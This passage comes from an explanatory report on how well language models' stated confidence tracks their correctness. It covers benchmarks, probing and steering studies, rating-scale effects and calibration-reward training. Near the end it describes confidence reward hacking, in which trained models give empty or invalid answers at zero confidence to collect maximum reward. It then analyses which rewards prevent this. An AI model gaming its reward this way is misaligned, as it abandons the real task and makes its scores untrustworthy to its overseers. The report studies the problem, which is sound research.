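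The most likely explanation is that they often stated confidence in their own answer instead, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done. Mixing the two readings would make even informative confidence look random. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two figures are 66% and 69.3%, so its answers mostly agreed with its numbers. Part of its lead in skill score may therefore come from following the instructions.

### Ranking open problems without knowing the odds

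Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested confidence on problems with no known answer. In August 2026 they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The team later dropped eight conjectures that had already been settled and five that didn't state a clear question.

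The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems (10.3%), with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. It had put its chance of success at 61.7% on average. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. If it had known its success rate in advance and always stated that, it would have scored 0.093.

Its probabilities still put the problems in a useful order. It solved 3 of the 61 problems it gave less than a 70% probability, and 6 of the 26 it gave 70% or more. Its AUROC was 0.714. A mathematician with time for only a few of the problems would have done better to start with those it gave the highest probabilities.

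Murphy's decomposition, applied to the published groups of problems, shows how a model can rank problems well by confidence but have a poor Brier score. The reliability term is about 0.267, while resolution is only 0.010. Replacing the confidences in each group with the group's actual success rate would lower the Brier score to about 0.083, slightly better than the 0.093 that a constant confidence scores. Part of that improvement would be luck, because the correction would be fitted to and scored on the same 87 results.

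The ranking itself is uncertain because there were only nine successes. Five of them came from two families of related conjectures, where one idea settled several problems. Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). The model also didn't do a fixed amount of work on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ratings look informative. Since it kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, we don't know how it would have used the lower half of the scale.

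The study describes a recurring mistake in which the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. It reduced one conjecture that it had rated at 85% to two explicit conditions that it couldn't verify. This suggests that attempting a proof might reveal more about the chance of success than the question alone does.

### Confidence before and after solving

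*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they answered 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first saw only the question and estimated its chance of solving it, with instructions not to try. It then answered. Finally, it saw the question with its answer and stated the probability that the answer was right.

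| Model and questions | ECE before / after | Brier before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 / 0.194 | 0.209 / 0.203 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 / 0.315 | 0.366 / 0.330 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 / 0.286 | 0.469 / 0.313 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.119 / 0.114 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 / 0.108 | 0.231 / 0.140 | 0.50 / 0.79 |
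| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 / 0.472 | 0.316 / 0.456 | 0.77 / 0.70 |

Claude's mathematics results show most clearly that attempting a problem can make confidence more informative. Before solving, its confidence was no better than a constant at separating the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong. After solving, its AUROC was 0.79, a large improvement even allowing for the wide margins of error. On trivia, solving changed little, perhaps because writing down a recalled fact adds no information.

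On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE fell by 0.2 but its AUROC hardly moved, so its stated confidence came closer to its accuracy but didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. Claude got worse on the same puzzles by every measure. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

Both before and after solving, GPT-5.4's Brier scores on mathematics and logic are above 0.25, the highest possible flat baseline, and so are Claude's on logic. In each case, the model would have scored better by always stating its actual accuracy, or even by always stating 50%.

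Kale capped replies at 450 tokens, which is short for a worked mathematical solution. If the limit cut some answers off, a model could easily have lowered its confidence because its solution was visibly unfinished. Solving first might then help less when answers are complete.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and calibration changed little. But on 201 new questions about local events, taken from Marathi-language news, the AUROC of confidence before solving was only 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, and after solving it was 0.58 and 0.62. Kale notes that the local questions differ from the trivia in more than their subject, so a lack of local knowledge may not be the only cause of the low scores.

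### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on 2,500 hard academic questions and a calibration error based on the confidence stated with each answer. The error is a variant of ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

In late November 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points. The second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points, the lowest on the leaderboard. A model that always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy would have an error of zero, and each of the top six models would have had an error below 6 points if it had always stated 50%.

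The leaderboard doesn't list Brier scores, but a model's Brier score can't be lower than the square of its calibration error. This is because, in any bin, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome is at least the square of the average difference. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 51 points, so its Brier score was at least 0.26. It would have done better by always stating 46.4%, which would have scored 0.249, however well its actual confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

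The same is true of at least 44 of the 53 models with a listed calibration error. For the model in first place, the minimum is 0.152 and the flat baseline is 0.248, so it could have done better or worse than the baseline.

Calibration errors on this exam have fallen a long way since it came out in early 2025, when all the models had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. But errors would fall in much the same way if confidence never changed and only accuracy rose. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 85 points when it gets 5% right and 35 points when it gets 55% right. The top model's figures are exactly what it would get by always stating about 94%. Constant confidence that high can't explain the figures for the second-place model, whose average confidence was at most 66.5%.

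A model's skill score can depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best Brier scores on *ConfidenceBench*, with a skill score of 0.44. In February 2026, the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed its accuracy on the exam as 34.4% and its error as 46 points, which means its skill score there was below 0.1.

Some of the overconfidence comes from how the organisers built the exam. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, which removed the questions on which high confidence would have been justified. The answer key is also unreliable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged 668 questions sound as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models were 7 to 10 points more accurate on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points more accurate on items where the question or answer had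 been wrong. For a model that always states 90%, each extra point of accuracy reduces the calibration error by one point.

Much less evidence is available for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, compared with 72.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 71.3% for Gemini 4 Neon. These results don't include calibration figures, and Scale Labs also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 without one. Fable 5.2 could get a Brier score of 0.159 by always stating 80% confidence, so a low raw score on this set would be weak evidence that its confidence was informative.

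### Why a model's confidence is flat

A high share of confident errors does not by itself show that a model's confidence is constant. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits question-answering agents from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks with buried evidence, the agents gave a confidence of about 80 or more for 72% of their 167 wrong answers, and less than 50 for only 9%. The agents were overconfident, but if they had given a confidence of 99 for most of their right answers, their confidence scores would still have been useful for finding errors.

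Comparisons between models don't show what causes flat confidence either, because the models differ in many ways at once. The reasoning and chat models that Michael and colleagues tested came from different developers and varied in size and age. The GPT-5 results on *ConfidenceBench* are closer to an experiment, since three entries are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.117 at the middle one and 0.121 at the highest. Some reasoning may therefore help, but scores varied by around 0.01 from run to run, and the highest setting brought no further gain.

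A survey usually can't show whether a model's constant confidence was honest, because the questions may all have been about equally hard for it. LifeEval is an exception, because its prompts state the margin that makes a question easy or hard. *SciPredict* (2026) provides different evidence of difficulty, in the form of ratings by human experts. It asked models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences and to rate their own confidence. The models' accuracy barely rose with their confidence, but it was higher on the results that the experts rated easier to predict. The questions therefore did differ in difficulty for the models, and people could partly tell which ones were easier. It is harder to establish whether the models had the same information and failed to use it, because an expert may recognise a predictable experiment from knowledge that a model lacks.

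## Whether flat confidence hides knowledge the model has

If a model's token probabilities or its agreement across samples separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the model has information about its correctness that a flat stated confidence fails to report. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. None of the four models in that experiment answered more than half of these questions correctly. In all four, the probabilities of the answer letters had an AUROC of at least 0.62, so Gemma's almost constant stated confidence left out information that its output probabilities contained.

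These signals don't all use the same information, which limits what the comparison can show. Agreement among ten samples uses ten attempts, but a model usually has only one of them in its context when it states its confidence. A classifier trained on a model's internal state also learns from graded answers that the model isn't given. A good result for either signal shows that researchers can extract the information from the model, but not that the model could have stated it.

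### Three signals from five small models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* makes this comparison in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical. The team registered its hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies (87%).

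The models' numerical confidence agreed poorly with their responses in other formats. In one format, they chose one of five labels, from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. In another, they could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model with a 90% chance should always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the numbers and the labels, −0.07 between the numbers and the decision to answer, and 0.25 between the labels and that decision, all below the 0.60 that the team had set as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

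The audit compares the labels with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a linear probe. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and researchers fit the weights so that the total predicts something of interest. This probe predicted whether the ten answers would disagree, using activations from before the model had written anything.

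The table adds the probe to the earlier comparison of stated labels and agreement on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Its ECE figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use 15 bins instead of 10. The skill scores and the last row are calculated from the published results.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated labels, converted to probabilities | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
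| Linear probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE of the three signals, even though the same models gave confidence of at least 90% on most questions, because of how the team converted it to probabilities. They gave each label a fixed probability and then calibrated the results separately for each combination of model and question set. Suppose a model labels every answer CERTAIN and is right 28% of the time. If CERTAIN stands for 95%, its ECE is 0.67 and its Brier score is 0.65. Calibration replaces the 95% with the observed 28%, which cuts ECE to about zero and the Brier score to 0.20. The confidence is still the same for every question, so its AUROC is still 0.5. In 9 of the 10 combinations in the table, calibrated stated confidence never went above 50%.

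Calibration may also make stated confidence look more informative than it was. If a model always says CERTAIN on both an easy set and a hard one, calibrating the sets separately turns that answer into two different constants, which raises resolution because they distinguish the sets. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output was only 0.09 before calibration and 0.83 afterwards, mostly because the combinations differ in difficulty. Agreement and the probe benefit from this too, so it is fairest to compare the signals with each other, and agreement is still ahead.

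By this test, the flat confidence was at least partly a failure of reporting. The probe supports this less strongly than agreement does. On 9 of 11 factual combinations, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. The probe may therefore have detected types of question that tend to be hard, rather than whether the model could recall a particular fact. Even so, a model that lowered its confidence on such questions would get a better Brier score. The audit covers one family of small, fairly old models, and the table includes only 10 of its 30 combinations.

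### Probing and steering

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict correctness in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the probe learned to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

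A second probe predicted the number that the model would state when asked only to rate its chances. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so Miao and Ungar could compare the two directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its predictive power. Activations along different directions often vary together, so the two probes' outputs could still be strongly correlated, but the correlations were mostly between 0.23 and 0.36. Stated confidence therefore contained only a little of the information about accuracy.

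Probes can show only that information is present, so researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects the output. They add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes. Miao and Ungar found their steering direction by giving a model the same question with different notes, some telling it to be cautious and others to trust itself, and subtracting the activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. On mathematics questions, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% when steered down and 86% when steered up. Steering by a fixed amount changes the average but cannot lower confidence more on hard questions than on easy ones.

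To do that, they set the strength of the push separately for each question to make the stated number match the accuracy probe's estimate. ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The average distance between stated confidence and the success rate fell from between 20 and 40 points to about 10. The comparison doesn't include a constant forecaster, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from confidence varying informatively across questions and how much from a better average level. The Brier scores can't be compared with those elsewhere, because they measure the distance from a success rate over 50 attempts rather than from a single right or wrong outcome.

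Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' poor confidence is a failure to read out information they already have. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because a probe trained on graded answers supplied the information about each question, and steering then wrote the probe's estimate into the model's output. This doesn't show that the model already had a working way to get that information into its output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, a probe could detect one type of failure with more than 80% accuracy, but steering in a fixed direction didn't correct it.

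They also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were less aligned when the same prompt asked for a rating and a solution. The cosine similarity between the two directions was up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked to solve the problem may be enough to cause the interference.

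Stated confidence also depends on the answer the model has just given. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence on trivia was reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. They copied the activations at the line break after one answer into the same position after another answer. When the copy came from a low-confidence answer, the model's confidence in the second answer fell, though that answer and its question hadn't changed. Copying between two high-confidence answers had no such effect. The model had therefore formed something like a confidence estimate before it reached the request for one, and the estimate contained information that the answer's token probabilities didn't.

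Kumaran's later experiment suggests what some of that information is. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later saw their answers again and chose whether to show each one to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For token probabilities the difference was 0.02. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Stated confidence can therefore vary with a stable internal state without helping anyone find errors.

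### Changing the rating scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed the question rather than the model, asking six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers on different scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%.

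The measure of informative spread was a ratio from signal detection theory, which is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence uses all the information that went into the answer. With a scale from 0 to 20, the average ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.82 and ECE fell by 0.02 to 0.04, so both the level and the spread of confidence seemed to improve slightly. A scale from 60 to 100 made results worse. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale but only 3 on the 60 to 100 scale, and its ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

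The most unusual scale ran from 3 to 38. Only 7 of its 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but 58% to 68% of the replies were. Many replies also fell well outside the allowed range, up to 21% for one model. By the paper's measure of variety, every model's confidence varied more on this scale than on the standard one. But it carried less information, since the ratio fell for every model, in Gemini's case from 0.74 to 0.50.

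Some of the figures for informative spread contradict each other, so they should be treated with caution. If Gemini stated 100 as often as reported, and was right as often as reported when it did, its AUROC can't have been above about 0.64 on any of the three question sets, yet the reported average is 0.79. The ratio also depends on fixed cutoffs at 90% and 95% of the scale. A reply of 95 is above the lower cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 but below it on a scale from 60 to 100, so the ratio could change even if the model gave the same numbers. The clustering on round numbers is better supported than the advantage of the scale from 0 to 20.

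Replacing the numbers with words can have a larger effect. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases where it should be certain and cases where it should not. In the second kind, the model expressed certainty 80% of the time when it rated itself with a number, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it used words. In all three formats it expressed certainty when it should, so switching to words made its confidence differ more between the two kinds of case, as well as lowering it on average.

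A printed number also doesn't show how close the model came to printing a different one. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) replaces the printed "95" with an average over the digits that Qwen3-32B could have written, weighted by their probabilities, so two replies of 95 can get different scores. These averages carried useful information beyond the token probabilities of the answers. Averaging won't help much if nearly all the probability is on one number, though. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, most of it was on the highest rating even in the uncertain cases.

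### Changing the answer being rated

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's own turn of the conversation than when it was in the user's. The increase ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B, and it was 11 points for GPT-5.2. When models gave their confidence in words instead of percentages, the average increase was 27 points.

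Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own mostly lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The models rated all four options of each question in turn, so only a quarter of the rated answers were right, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily under both presentations. The ratings for a question's four options should have added up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the team asked, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting an answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but these results don't show that it makes confidence much more useful for finding errors.

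Kim and Kang tested more directly whether differences in confidence track correctness by having five open models rate answers that the researchers supplied. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and favored the wrong one in 22%. The form of the answer had a larger effect. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of an answer, switching from one correct form to another raised confidence by 11 points. Models also rated their own wrong answers about as highly as the correct ones, even though the prompt didn't say where either came from.

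It can be informative when a model gives high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have a model produce alternatives to its answer and rate each one separately. If the ratings, including the one for the original answer, add up to more than 100%, they divide the confidence in the original answer by the total. For example, if a model gives 60% to an actor being born in 1980 and 60% to 1990, the adjusted confidence in each is 50%. The method also gives less weight to alternatives that overlap in meaning. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that models tend to accept whatever claim is in front of them when they know little about the subject. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B's total confidence was higher on average for trivia questions it got wrong.

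The adjustment's effect on informative spread depended on how confidence was measured. When Qwen3-8B was asked whether an answer was correct and the probability of "yes" was used as its confidence, the adjustment lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. On harder factual questions, where the models stated their confidence as numbers, the adjustment was compared with a prompt that asked for several answers and their probabilities together. For GPT-4.1, ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.213, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.632 to 0.607. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 0.535 to 0.208 and AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.595. In both models, the adjustment mainly corrected the level of confidence, and agreement among samples had a much higher AUROC of about 0.75.

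Wang and Stengel-Eskin also measured flatness directly, as the share of question pairs with different confidence. The full method, which averages the adjusted number with agreement among samples, raised this share from 67% to 99.8% for Qwen3-8B. Adding random decimals would also have raised it, so the rise in AUROC is the better evidence that the method helps.

### How the prompt can change the verdict

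Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, and Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers shows how much this affects discrimination. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. When they measured the token probabilities of the same answers after a bare question, the average was 0.568, which suggests that the models had no knowledge missing from their stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.757, higher than for stated confidence, which suggests that some knowledge was missing.

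The stated numbers were the same in both comparisons, so the prompt had changed how informative the variation in the token signal was, not just the signal's level. Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt. Adding a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put the token signal slightly ahead of the stated numbers.

The original prompt is better for this test because the model was working from it when it stated its confidence. A poor result from a different prompt is weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

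### Habit, tuning or missing knowledge

A habit of using round numbers explains part of the flatness. Dai and Wang found that two open models, when writing their confidence on the standard scale, gave more than 90% of the probability to multiples of five. They suggest that such numbers are common in training data, though they didn't test this by changing the data. This habit explains why a model states 95 rather than 93, but not why it states 95 on both right and wrong answers. In the example with easy and hard questions, the honest model needs only two round numbers, 90 and 50, to state everything it knows. And when Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations after an answer, the stated confidence also changed, which wouldn't happen if the number were only a habit.

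There is good evidence that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, makes models more overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after tuning. When they measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation added another 0.03. When the models stated their confidence as percentages, the average Brier score rose from 0.34 before tuning to 0.55 with both tuning and conversation formatting.

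But the untuned models were already poor at stating percentages. Because a quarter of the rated answers were right, always stating 25% would have given a Brier score of 0.1875, and only one of the six untuned models, Llama 3.1 70B, did better. Similarly, the one untuned model in the Qwen2.5 audit used almost only the labels CERTAIN and NO_IDEA, so the team had to drop its planned comparison with the tuned version. Tuning clearly raises the level of stated confidence, but these results don't show how much informative spread it removes, because ECE and the Brier score both depend on that level too. Miao and Ungar found that steering directions from untuned models still worked after tuning, lowering one Llama model's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, so tuning hadn't erased the direction that controls the level.

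Missing knowledge is harder to rule out, because the alternative signals are often weak too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a probe reading the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and calibrated token probabilities reached 0.62. This is close to the earlier example with success rates of 75% and 65%, where varying confidence to match those rates hardly improved the Brier score. If a model can't predict its errors much better than that, its confidence would be nearly flat even if it reported it honestly.

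Other results suggest that models may have knowledge their stated confidence doesn't reflect. In the Qwen2.5 audit, agreement among samples had nearly twice the skill score of stated confidence, and one of the small vision-language models described earlier had an internal signal far better than its stated confidence. How much knowledge flat confidence hides therefore varies a great deal between models and tasks.

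Not knowing which answers are right also doesn't justify a constant confidence that is far too high. Gemma 4 31B needed only a rough idea of how often it was right on MMLU-Pro to state 50 instead of 100. Stating 50 every time would have cut its Brier score from about 0.5 or more to 0.25.

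## What happens when models are trained on calibration rewards

A developer can also try to correct a model's stated confidence through training, usually with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training question, and a script gives each response a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

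The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores a model with that accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence.

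### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues then subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward and named the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c for the stated confidence and y again for the outcome, 1 or 0, the reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

At a stated confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49. At 1.0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

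p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so honest reporting gives the highest score, p². Because p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier four-option example, where a model could improve its ATB score by choosing a worse answer, the best option now scores 0.25 and the second best 0.0625.

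This reward only slightly favors a model whose confidence varies with its chance of being right. In the example with success rates of 90% and 50%, a model that always states 100% scores 0.40 per question, one that always states 70% scores 0.49, and one that states the true rate for each question scores 0.53. Switching from 100% to the best constant therefore adds 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 gained by then learning to tell the easy questions from the hard ones.

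### How much of RLCR's gain a constant could match

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question, which made some questions much harder. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The table gives results on HotpotQA, with flat baselines calculated from the published accuracies.

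| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Flat baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.239 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B, RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.237 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.58 |

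Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about one point and improved its Brier score by 0.16. The correctness-only model could have gained about 0.14 of that by always stating 63% confidence. The rest required stating higher confidence for answers that were more likely to be correct, and the RLCR model's stated confidence did vary, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. The other two models improved less. OLMo-2 only matched the score it would have got by always stating the same confidence, and Qwen3-8B would still have scored better that way.

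Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

On six other question sets, the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B had an average AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for the correctness-only model. CommonsenseQA, one of the six, was an exception for calibration. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated there by coincidence, because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question and was right about 90% of the time.

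### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They applied the reward only to the confidence. The reward was the negative of the logarithmic penalty, with confidence kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty was never infinite.

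Before training, Llama 3 8B mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Training lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Its stated confidence was then more informative than agreement among samples (AUROC 0.821) or a trained probe (0.817). The same method raised the AUROC of four other small models to between 0.86 and 0.91.

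After training, the model stated much more informative confidence numbers on trivia without becoming more accurate, so missing knowledge was not the only reason its confidence there had been uninformative. Some of what it learned was probably specific to trivia, because the gains were smaller elsewhere. On medical exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 but ECE didn't improve.

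Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with much less success. They started from their correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, about the same as the flat baseline. The model had mostly learned a better constant confidence. They suspect that the earlier training on correctness had left the model with too little variety in its outputs to learn from.

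### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the Brier penalty is the whole reward and training also affects the answers, a model can get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Almost any model can do this on any question. An honest model, which reports its probability p of being correct, gets −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless the outcome is certain. Training can teach a model to answer wrongly without any plan to cheat, because responses that happen to be wrong with low confidence get above-average rewards and become more common.

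Damani and colleagues ran this experiment too. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both perfect, and its accuracy was zero.

Adding 1 for a right answer removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 under the Brier penalty, but not under the logarithmic one. With the log penalty, a model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average. This is −0.19 at p = 0.5 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65, so below that point the deliberately wrong answer scores higher, at 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the log penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the Brier penalty,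 it made real guesses and got 34.4% of them right. The prompt had offered the invalid answer as a choice for unsure cases, which made it easy to find. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log penalty didn't fall into this pattern and reached 59.5% accuracy.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If both change smoothly, the reward is safe under three conditions:

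1. For every c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two rewards. A model that states its true chance then gains nothing on average from a slightly different number.
2. As c rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
3. At confidences close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition ensures that an honest model doesn't lose reward by becoming more accurate. As its chance of being right rises, its average reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c). If this difference isn't negative at a confidence of 0, it can't be negative at higher confidence, because f never falls and g never rises. RLCR only just meets the condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer at that confidence earns −1, and the reward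 becomes exploitable on questions the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

Tan and colleagues also show how to build safe rewards from a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, passing earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. If the model takes the quiz at every threshold and must answer wherever t is below its stated confidence, the weighted sum of its scores is a safe reward for any non-negative weights that keep the total finite. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the RLCR reward.

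### Giving up on the harder questions

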